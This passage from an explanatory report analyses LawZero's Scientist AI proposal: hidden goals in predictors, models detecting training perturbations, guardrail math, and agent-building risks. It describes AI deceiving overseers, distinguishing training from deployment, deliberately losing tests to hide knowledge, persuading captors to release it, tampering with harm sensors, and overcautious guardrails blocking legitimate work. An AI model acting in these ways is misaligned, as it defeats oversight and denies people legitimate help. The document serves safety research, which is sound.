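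When asked a different question, such as which sentence was about animals, the models still answered at least 95 per cent correctly over a range of strengths at which they could also locate the disturbance, so they weren't simply drawn to the disturbed sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the models only one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. No model answered yes more than 13 per cent of the time when the sentence was undisturbed. At the strongest settings in the same range of strengths, most models answered yes at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and 96 per cent for noise.

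Telling the two disturbances apart was harder. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, named each kind more accurately as the disturbance got stronger. They did this with the labels "dropout" and "noise" and with the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels. According to the models' documentation, none of the eight was trained with either disturbance. The researchers could test earlier versions of one model, Olmo, and a version trained only to predict text located disturbances better than chance.

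This weakens the argument that a predictor would have no way to tell training from use. But the researchers asked the models directly, and no model used what it detected to behave differently. Real dropout would also affect every sentence, so a network would have no undisturbed text for comparison. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on models that had dropout in training, and say developers need to ensure that a model can't distinguish training from use. Developers could leave out dropout, as many now do, but other clues, such as the style of the training questions, would be harder to remove. Fornasiere and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its recent models can tell the training and deployment distributions apart.

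### Agents inside the model of the world

A predictor of human affairs has to represent agents, because people and organisations cause much of what it predicts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that some of the agents in a predictor's theories might try to influence the real world:

1. A good predictor considers many theories of the world and favours those that fit past observations.
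2. In some of these theories, intelligent beings outside our world produce the observations.
3. The beings do so in case a predictor somewhere is simulating them and looking for a theory that fits exactly these data.
4. Once the predictor trusts the theory, the beings insert a well-timed false prediction, chosen to make people build an AI that serves the beings' interests.
5. "Intelligent beings promoting their interests" is a simple idea, so a predictor that favours simple theories should take it seriously.

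Christiano thinks this is possible rather than likely for the AI people will actually build. Cohen and Hutter reply that the theory isn't simple. The beings don't know what our data look like, so they have to pick at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit, and they happen to pick ours. A rival theory, without the beings, is that our data come from a random world of this kind. Suppose picking out our world takes 100 bits in either theory, and describing the beings and their plan takes another 40. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, the theory with the beings gets about a trillionth of its rival's weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the theory with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives.

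A less exotic version of the argument appeared in a 2025 online discussion of a proposal for stand-alone world models. A commenter argued that an accurate model of our world must contain agents who consider that they might be in a simulation, and that some of them would try to influence whoever was running it. The proposal's author replied that a model for biology or physics could learn from data without agents, and that a good model would describe people abstractly instead of simulating their thoughts. The author also argued that an agent escaping from a simulation would be an error in the model, which a powerful enough learning process should fix like any other. The commenter doubted that anyone could remove agents' influence from data without making the model unreliable. LawZero can't leave agents out in any case, because its Predictor has to learn from human text and forecast what people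 will do.

Bengio and colleagues respond that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one itself. If a theory with a hidden malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find out by asking the system to explain its data. The posterior would also predict that the agent would do harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

This works for a malicious agent that the theory places in our world, such as an AI system that wrote some of the training documents. It works less well for Christiano's beings, because they could falsely predict that a dangerous action is harmless, and the posterior would then assign that action a low risk. The only protection would be a prior that gives such theories very little weight, and Cohen and Hutter's argument is a reason to expect one.

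### When several theories fit

A hidden goal could also affect answers to questions that the data don't settle. Suppose an inner optimiser's goal is for the hospital in the earlier example to stop using its treatment. It only has to make the network assign all its probability to the theory that the treatment is harmful, which fits the records as well as the true theory does.

In principle, LawZero's training target leaves the network no freedom to choose its own probabilities, because the loss penalises any that differ from the posterior. In practice, an inner optimiser would have the most freedom to influence answers on questions where the network approximates the posterior poorly.

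David Krueger made a similar argument about imitation in 2019. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a network might adopt the simpler idea wherever both fit the examples. The two ideas could lead to very different behaviour later, since the best possible way might involve taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter reply that a network has to explain all its data together, and a theory in which people act as humans do except in a few special situations is more complicated than one without exceptions. No human has ever acted optimally in this extreme sense, so the data should rule out the "best possible way" idea.

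Their reply works because there are many examples of human behaviour, but it doesn't help when the data fit the theories equally well, as the hospital records do.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, whether the danger comes from an inner optimiser or something else. They don't try to show that inner optimisers are impossible.

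People choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how much the system may raise the event's log-odds compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a limit of 1 would allow a risk of 1 per cent to rise to about 2.7 per cent. A Predictor is dangerous if it exceeds the limit even when a guardrail checks its answers. The probabilities in this test come from the exact posterior, so "dangerous" means dangerous according to the best conclusion from the data, which may be wrong.

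The theorem then sorts all possible Predictors into loss bands, each containing Predictors with nearly the same training loss. Most networks with random weights predict badly, so the share of dangerous ones among them reveals little about accurate networks. Comparing networks within a band avoids this problem. Two quantities matter:

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
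- C, the enrichment constant, is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

and the proof takes three lines:

1. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability of being in the band times the share of dangerous Predictors there.
2. Within each band, that share is at most C times what it was before training, and so at most C × R.
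3. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the total is also at most C × R.

If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training can multiply this share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the upper limit is 1, which is true of any probability.

The proof is correct but simple. Bengio and colleagues formally require only that C be finite, which is always true when the number of bands is finite, because no share can grow beyond 1. The theorem is therefore useful only if there is some reason to believe C × R is small.

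They also give a simpler result that doesn't rely on the assumption about C. As training approaches the posterior, the Predictor's risk approaches that of the posterior itself. So if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, a Predictor close enough to it is safe too. The bound also covers the earlier steps of training, which matters because real training always stops before it reaches the posterior exactly.

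The safety of the posterior is a separate assumption. A guardrail that permits only a tiny increase in risk per answer may still permit a large increase over many answers. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the increases accumulate, the total is 10, enough to turn a risk of 1 per cent into one above 99 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would need a rule connecting the limit on each answer to the limit on total risk, such as a fixed amount of added risk that all its answers must share.

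### Ten thousand errors or one mistake

The main reason to expect a small R is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 initially healthy users might take 100 harmful replies to each, so the Predictor would have to wrongly classify 10,000 replies as safe. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

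Suppose that all the errors have one cause, such as a false belief that becoming dependent on a chatbot is harmless. If 1 per cent of Predictors have this belief, 1 per cent make all 10,000 errors. Even if the share were only 10^−6, the tiny figure for independent errors would be irrelevant.

Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example shows how much the bound depends on C. A network with random weights has no beliefs about chatbots, so a false belief of this kind would have to develop in training. If training raised the share of dangerous Predictors from 10^−20,000 to 1 per cent, C would be at least 10^19,998. The theorem would still hold, but the bound would be no lower than 1 per cent.

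R may not be tiny either. An untrained network might give almost the same probability to everything. Its predictions would then hardly differ between releasing a harmful reply and withholding it, so a guardrail that compares the two would let every reply through. Such a network has no hidden goal, and nobody would use it. But R is the share in the worst band, so one band full of such networks could make the simple bound useless for all the others.

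### Treating each band separately

An appendix to the 2026 paper avoids this problem by giving every band its own limit:

P(dangerous, given the band) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

The term dΨ measures how rare dangerous Predictors are in the band, where d is roughly the number of questions on which Predictors in the band can differ and Ψ is how much each question adds to that rarity. N is the number of patterns of error that would lead to the harm. K₀ allows for random starting weights that favour these patterns, and K allows for anything in training that favours them.

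Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow with m, the number of independent errors needed for the harm. Since m should be far smaller than d, dΨ should be much larger than the other terms. In the simplest case, they treat a Predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space with d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, these m dimensions account for a fraction m/d of the arrow's squared length. The chance that they account for some larger fraction v is at most exp(−(d/2) × D), where

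D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)), with b = m/d

Suppose d is a million and m is 10,000, so b is 0.01, and a Predictor is dangerous if v reaches 0.02. D is then about 0.0039, and the chance of a dangerous Predictor is below 10^−849. But networks generalise, so their errors on similar questions tend to occur together. If the errors vary in only 100 independent ways, one of which matters for the harm, b and D stay the same but the upper limit on that chance rises to 0.82, which rules out very little.

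Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, saying that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. So the appendix identifies what someone would have to measure but doesn't include the measurements.

### Would the same argument rule out useful skills?

In the 2025 talk, Bengio used the game of Go to argue that training is very unlikely to produce an agentic predictor by chance. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a game takes about 100 good moves, a player who chose at random would win with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio argues that agentic predictors are similarly rare among all predictors.

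Yet training does produce strong Go players, although they are rare among random networks. Rarity doesn't prevent training from producing a skill it rewards, because each small improvement makes the next easier to find. The argument therefore depends on Bengio's other condition, that training never rewards bringing about outcomes in the world.

Skills that training produces without rewarding them are a harder test of the independence calculation. Nobody trained the models in LawZero's experiment to locate disturbances in their own activations, but most of them did so perfectly at some disturbance strengths. Each test used at least 1,000 questions with two possible answers, so a network that guessed would get them all right with probability at most 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301. The independence calculation would therefore have implied beforehand that training could never produce this skill by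 accident. The models presumably get every answer right through some general ability that they acquired because it helps with other tasks.

Noticing a disturbance doesn't make predictions worse, but an agent that hides its goal has to underestimate harm, which raises the loss. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give questions about safety a minimum weight, so that these errors count.

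This protects much better against widespread deception than against narrow deception. Suppose questions about safety make up 1 per cent of training, a network is badly wrong on one in a million of them, and each error adds 5 to the log loss. The average loss then rises by only 0.00000005, which would hardly affect training. An inner optimiser that distorted only a few crucial answers could therefore remain in the same loss band as an honest network. Bengio and colleagues limit the theorem to harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't apply if a few modest errors are enough to cause the harm.

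The rarity argument gives some reason to think that deception won't arise by chance. But it gives little evidence about whether a general ability useful for prediction, such as planning or modelling the training process, could turn into deception. Ruling that out would require knowing what training does within a loss band, which nobody has measured.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may represent a fact internally without including it in its answers. The problem of getting its answers to reflect what it represents is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, after a 2021 report by Christiano and two colleagues. As the report describes the problem, developers can train a network only on facts they can check, so it may learn to give the answers people would conclude are right instead of answers that reflect what it represents.

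Bengio claims a partial solution. The Predictor can be thought of as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. If it is trained only on statements whose truth is certain, then with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be correct. It may still answer "unknown" when it has worked out the truth, but this could be harmless as long as it never confidently states a falsehood, because a guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

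Whether an action will cause harm is usually uncertain, so it can't easily be classed as true or false. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. "The posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, given the prior and the data, even if nobody has calculated that probability. Users would also leave a margin for error. If they accept a risk of 1 per cent and the Predictor's estimates are at most 0.3 percentage points too low, they should approve an action only when the estimate is below 0.7 per cent.

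But someone has to know how large the error is. An inner optimiser whose goal was to get harmful actions approved would make the Predictor wrong about exactly those actions and accurate on the questions people can check. The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, where no such errors remain.

LawZero's Explainer offers some protection before that limit, because an answer has to be consistent with the statements behind it. Suppose the explanation includes a 50 per cent chance that a drug damages the liver and a 20 per cent chance that liver damage kills the patient. The probability of death must then be at least 10 per cent, and training would penalise an answer of 1 per cent. To hide the risk, the network would also have to misreport at least one of the other figures, which someone might notice or the data might contradict.

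Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal representations may have no equivalent in words, so the Explainer would never reveal them. They argue that the theorem doesn't require a complete solution to this problem, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and the theorem counts Predictors with such a pattern. This is true, but the case for safety then depends on C again. Without a way to look inside the network, people would have to trust that training doesn't favour networks whose hidden knowledge makes them dangerous.

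### What tests could show

Bengio and colleagues propose tests that could refute their claims. Researchers could train many networks independently, sort them into bands by loss, and attack them to see which are dangerous. If many networks in a narrow band were dangerous, the claim that they are rare would be false. Researchers could also check whether anything available to the training process, such as the size of the updates or the shape of the loss around a network, predicts which networks in a band are dangerous. If it predicted this strongly, that would suggest that training can favour dangerous networks by accident, and so that K is large.

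These tests are much better at refuting the claim than at supporting it, as Bengio and colleagues say. If researchers test 1,000 networks and find none dangerous, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such networks are dangerous. The tests also assume that researchers can recognise a dangerous network, which is hard if it behaves well during tests. Researchers can afford a thousand training runs only for small networks, which may lack the abilities that would make a hidden goal dangerous.

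R is also hard to measure in the lowest-loss bands, which matter most, because randomly sampled weights almost never produce an accurate network. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics for estimating how common rare states are, which might help. They also suggest that adding noise could keep training from concentrating on dangerous networks, though no one has tested this. But LawZero's own experiment suggests that some kinds of noise could also help a network detect that it is in training.

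*AI Safety* (2026), a published response to the proposal, calls the Scientist AI an important approach to safety by design but recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls. Such checks would be most valuable if they didn't rely on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, since a hidden goal would distort those estimates.

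## What turns a causal model into an agent

Even a predictor with no hidden goal can become part of an agent if people connect it to other software. The more of an agent's ability comes from its model of the world, the less they have to add.

### Capable agents need models

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which a trivial rule could do. It doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of this.

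Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result. In their setting, a decision-maker observes some variables, makes a choice and receives a score. Someone then changes the environment, for example by forcing a variable to take a certain value, and tells the decision-maker what has changed. The decision-maker must then choose well without retraining. Regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible one. If regret is zero for every such change, including random mixtures of changes, an observer who knows the scoring rule can use the choices alone to work out the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. If regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model that may miss weak causal links.

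The hospital example shows how the proof works. Suppose the treatment's side effects are as bad as losing 17 percentage points of recovery chance. Treatment raises a mild patient's chance of recovery by 10 points and a severe patient's by 20, so treating a whole ward is worthwhile only if more than 70 per cent of its patients are severe. A doctor who can't see severity won't treat a ward where half the patients are severe. An observer who doesn't know that figure can find it as follows:

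1. Make a randomly chosen share of the patients severe, and tell the doctor how large the share is.
2. Raise the share until the doctor starts treating. This happens at 40 per cent, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.
3. Work backwards from 40 per cent to the original figure of 0.5.
4. Set another variable, such as the patients' weight, and repeat. If the switching point moves, weight affects severity. If weight is only a symptom of severity, the switching point stays the same.

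The theorem has exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments that have zero probability of arising by chance. It also assumes that the best choice depends on the environment and that the choice affects the score without affecting the environment. Classifiers and forecasters meet this last condition, so many of the "agents" in the theorem are what this report calls predictors. A predictor that stays accurate however its environment changes therefore needs causal knowledge too, and it can't get it from records that don't determine which way the causal arrows point.

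Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whose rules stay the same and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent accepts any task made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including either-or tasks. Its success rate on each task is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer can then obtain an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with

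|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the error is at most about 0.05. The same limit applies to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if it keeps up that rate on tasks with 1,801 sub-goals. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if it maintains its success rate on long enough tasks.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, the mouse on ice reaches its chosen square three times in four. Its task is to step right from the middle square 100 times and bet on whether it will reach the right-hand square at most r times or more than r times. Its first move shows which bet it has taken. A competent mouse bets on "more than r" when r is 60 and on "at most r" when r is 90. It switches at about 75, which reveals the probability of 0.75. Repeating this for every state and action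 recovers the whole model.

The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. For example, a mouse that always steps towards the cheese acts optimally whether it slips one time in ten or four times in ten.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some tasks, which violates the theorem's competence assumption, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

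Such an agent's model may still leave out some causes. If two variables change in the same step, an agent can handle every task without knowing which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

### Models don't need goals

These theorems show that competence requires knowledge, but they don't show that a system with knowledge will have goals. The hospital's table of recovery rates, for example, contains a causal model of the treatment, yet a table printed on paper has no goals.

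Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the full causal model can work out the best policy for any scoring rule that depends on the model's variables, without collecting more data. The model is therefore neutral between these goals, but it contains most of what a planner needs to pursue any of them.

Richens and colleagues suggest using their result for safety, by extracting a world model from a capable agent and inspecting it. In principle, this is another way to get a predictor. But the procedure relies on the agent trying to win its bets. An agent that understood the test and wanted to hide its knowledge could lose some bets on purpose, which would make the extracted model wrong.

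### A planning loop

A short program can turn the hospital's predictor into an agent:

1. List the possible actions, which here are treating everyone and treating no one.
2. Ask the predictor for the chance of recovery under each action. It returns 0.70 and 0.55.
3. Select the action with the higher figure.
4. Carry it out, add the results to the records the predictor uses, and start again.

The program chooses treatment. If someone changes "higher" to "lower" in the third step, the program withholds treatment, even though the predictor and both its answers are unchanged.

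The fourth step lets the system correct itself. Suppose a contaminated batch of the drug reduces the recovery rate of treated patients to 0.40. As the results come in, the predictor's estimate for treatment falls below 0.55, and the program stops giving the drug. Without anyone retraining it, the system has changed its behaviour because its actions now have different effects. That makes it an agent by the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues.

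Longer plans take more than a few lines of code. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences to compare, and if the actions are emails or computer programs, there are too many to list. A practical planner needs something, such as a language model, to propose promising candidates, which it can then grade using the predictor.

This kind of search tends to find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 drugs have no effect, so the true chance of recovery with each is 0.55, and the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.71 on average, which is higher than the 0.70 for the treatment that works. Similarly, a planner looking for actions with low estimated risk would tend to find ones whose risk the predictor underestimates. The exact Bayesian posterior would avoid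 this bias on average if its prior were right, because it would already discount surprising estimates. A trained network only approximates the posterior, so it has to be more accurate the more candidates a planner considers.

### Tools and agents

The debate over whether people could avoid building agents goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that later became MIRI. In his sense, a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure and shows people the result, while an agent also carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought advanced software would naturally develop as tools, and that MIRI had neglected this possibility.

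In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that route planning is an unusually easy case. Travel time covers most of what a driver wants, and the driver can look at the route before setting off. A plan to cure a disease might have side effects that no reader of a summary would notice. The software also needs some standard for choosing which plans to show and how to describe them, and a standard based on user approval favours persuasive descriptions. Yudkowsky concluded that making a powerful tool safe would take much of the same expertise as making an agent safe.

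LawZero's design avoids part of this problem because the Predictor returns the probability of a statement someone else has chosen and doesn't have to decide which plan looks best. But people can still overlook a side effect. The Predictor might be able to predict that a cancer drug causes blindness, but nobody would find out unless a person or a program queried it about that effect. A guardrail can query it about harm automatically, but only about kinds of harm its designers have described.

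In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve every decision slows the system down, so a firm whose software trades by itself will beat a firm whose software only advises a trader. Second, learning and thinking also involve choices, such as which data to collect, which calculation to run next and how to design the network. Systems that learn to make these choices well will become more intelligent, so even people who want a tool have a reason to put an agent inside it.

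The economic argument seems stronger. A system can learn which calculation to run next without learning to influence people, as Cohen and Hutter argued about a network's internal choices. Choosing data is riskier if it means running experiments, though people can use the predictor's estimates to make those choices themselves.

An agent may also come about without anyone deciding to build one. Suppose a hospital's software starts by printing recommendations. Doctors accept nearly all of them, so a manager has the software place the drug orders directly. Later, an engineer feeds patients' results back into it to keep its estimates current. Each change is sensible, but together they complete the planning loop. A reviewer who examined the changes one at a time could easily miss this.

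One objection to non-agentic AI is that nobody can make it safe. Another is that someone else will build agents regardless. If only the second is true, a safe predictor is still worth having, partly because people could ask it how to reduce the risk from those agents.

### Narrow outputs and no memory

Designers can make accidental agents less likely by limiting what a predictor can do. The Scientist AI's Predictor returns only a probability, so if it rounds its answer to two decimal places, each answer carries about 6.6 bits. That leaves little room for persuasion, and much less than a system that writes freely has. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) mentions informal role-plays in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk another person into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often.

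But limiting the information in each answer doesn't limit the total. A program that asked 1,500 questions could collect nearly 10,000 bits, enough to encode a plan of about a thousand words. A narrow output therefore protects mainly against a predictor manipulating whoever reads a single answer, and does little to stop a user who wants to extract a plan.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor to keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the network to follow a strategy across many answers. But some dangerous behaviour needs no memory. For example, a network could consistently underestimate the danger of one chemical without any record of its earlier answers.

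Having no memory at all would also weaken the guardrail. If someone splits a recipe for a poison into ten harmless-looking questions, a guardrail that checks each question alone may release all ten answers. One that also has access to the previous nine questions can detect that the tenth would complete the recipe. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow the scaffold to include a history of earlier questions when it checks for harm. This gives the system a kind of memory, but one kept as a written record that people can read and delete.

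### The guardrail rule

If a system needed to choose between actions, the scaffold's code would make that choice too. An auditor can read the code to see whether it maximises patients' recovery or profit, which is much harder to establish from a network's weights. But a readable goal can still be bad. For example, a program that minimises the number of patients recorded as ill might discourage doctors from keeping records.

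The guardrail is the main safety check in this code. Before the scaffold releases an answer q, it asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H is if it releases q and if it withholds q, given the context c. It then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability and logit stands for the log-odds. The scaffold counts a negative difference as zero and withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, Δ is about 0.41, and a guardrail with α = 0.1 would block it.

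The same method can check another company's agent. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before anything runs.

The rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which is often true of answers but less often of actions. A driverless car, for example, can't safely stop on a motorway whenever its next move looks risky. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent would need a cautious default action, and that situations where doing nothing is dangerous need a separate analysis.

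A bigger gap, noted above, is that many acceptable releases can add up to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted total among releases, either by giving each one a fixed allowance or by keeping a running total, but they leave the details to future work.

A fixed allowance for each release soon becomes very small. If 1,000 releases share a total increase of 1 in the log-odds, each can add only 0.001. Starting from a risk of 1 per cent, that is about a thousandth of a percentage point, and a network probably couldn't estimate risks that precisely. Keeping a running total of the added risk would be more practical, because most answers add almost none. But a few risky requests could use up the whole allowance, and the system would then have to refuse every question that carried any risk.

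The definition of H is another weak point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say they don't need a perfect definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable while the Predictor only answers questions, but a planner that searches thousands of actions for the highest-scoring one the guardrail will allow creates the kind of pressure that an imperfect definition might not withstand.

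### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

A guardrail that averages over theories may approve an action that the true theory rates as dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee that outvotes the one member who is right. They propose relying instead on the most worrying theory that is still plausible.

Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm, and three theories remain.

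| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average chance of harm is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 3 per cent, so an averaging guardrail allows the action. A cautious guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm under that theory, then uses the theory with the largest product. That theory is C, which gives a 60 per cent chance of harm, so the cautious guardrail blocks the action.

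Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the theory picked in this way gives a chance of harm at least as high as the true one. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging process, and that no two theories make identical predictions about them. The two theories of the hospital records violate the last assumption because they fit every record equally well.

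A second version drops both conditions. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction f of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among those theories. With f = 0.04, it keeps C and blocks the action, but raising f to 0.1 excludes C and allows the action. If f is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never underestimates the true chance of harm, however long it runs.

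The true theory of anything complicated will have a tiny prior probability. If the prior halves with each extra bit and the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, a 95 per cent guarantee requires f to be below about 4 × 10^−32. A guardrail that strict would have to consider theories that hardly anyone finds plausible, including some in which harmless actions cause disasters, so it might block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems.

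They tested these guardrails in a game that lasts up to 25 turns. On each turn, a player pulls one of ten levers and gets a reward, but if the reward is too large, the machine explodes and the game ends. The player gradually learns which levers give the largest rewards, and these are also the dangerous ones. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

The second cautious guardrail blocked almost every pull when f was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it blocked very few pulls when f was close to one, and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as the guardrail that averaged over theories. Another guardrail used the true chance of an explosion, which the others didn't have. It prevented almost all explosions when its limit was strict, but many games ended in an explosion when it allowed a risk of 10 per cent per pull. Even when the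 risk of each pull is known exactly, a limit on each pull can leave the total risk too high, because 25 pulls at 10 per cent each have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that interferes with how people record harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work. If f is small enough, the second cautious method is very likely to keep both theories. If one of them counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

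More recently, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language-model agents with guardrails that use a world model to predict the results of the agents' actions. Giving the predictions a greater role didn't steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agents' actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. These constraints could also leave more tasks unfinished, and they took much more computing. None of the world models was a Scientist AI, which might predict harm more accurately but would have the same drawbacks.

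### Building an agent on the predictor

Bengio has never ruled out agents. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio suggested that non-agentic AI might be a first step towards safe agents. By April 2026, this had become an explicit part of the research programme. Bengio told Wiblin that month that earlier presentations had focused too much on predictors without goals, when the world is demanding and building agents.

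The Predictor would still be used first as a guardrail around companies' existing agents. The next step would be to choose actions using its estimates of how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, Bengio expects to train such an agent with guarantees based on the same kind of mathematics. In July 2026, LawZero described such agentic extensions as current research.

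The agent's choice would depend largely on how it combined the two goals. Suppose drug A cures a patient with probability 0.70 and is safe with probability 0.99, while drug B cures with probability 0.90 and is safe with probability 0.80. If cure and safety are independent, the chance of achieving both is 0.69 with A and 0.72 with B. An agent that maximised this chance would choose B and accept a 20 per cent risk of harm. An agent that first ruled out any drug with a risk of harm above 5 per cent would choose A. The two agents differ by one line of code, which an auditor could check.

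Training a second network to propose good actions directly raises a harder problem. Developers would want such a network because asking the Predictor about every candidate action is slow. Its training would favour outputs for their predicted consequences, which consequence-invariance rules out for the Predictor. LawZero's main reason for expecting no hidden goals in the Predictor therefore wouldn't apply to the second network, which could also learn to exploit the Predictor's mistakes. A guarantee for the agent would need another basis, such as proof that the Predictor stays accurate on whatever actions the second network learns to propose.

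### The price of going without agents

Wiblin writes that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Researchers already use prediction to improve agents too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that predict how an agent's environment will respond to its actions. The researchers either keep this world model separate from the agent or combine the two in one system. If LawZero finds a better way to train predictors, other developers could use it to build better agents, since a more accurate model makes longer tasks possible.

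It is uncertain how much capability developers give up by avoiding agents. Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems because its training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin doubts this because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were more capable. Bengio answers that the companies don't yet understand the proposal and are too busy competing with one another to try a different method. Neither argument is strong evidence, and a direct comparison would require a full-scale Scientist AI, which would cost billions of dollars. Wiblin also reports that critics worry it could arrive too late to matter.

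How much usefulness a system loses by being non-agentic probably depends on the task. The loss is small for a forecast or a list of promising hypotheses, because the user only needs an answer. It is far larger for writing and repairing a program, which takes thousands of small actions, each depending on the result of the last.

Using the Predictor as a guardrail avoids this competition, because companies could keep their agents and pay only for the checks. But every check would cost money, and some blocked actions would be harmless. A company under pressure from faster rivals could save money by checking fewer actions or raising the threshold for blocking them.
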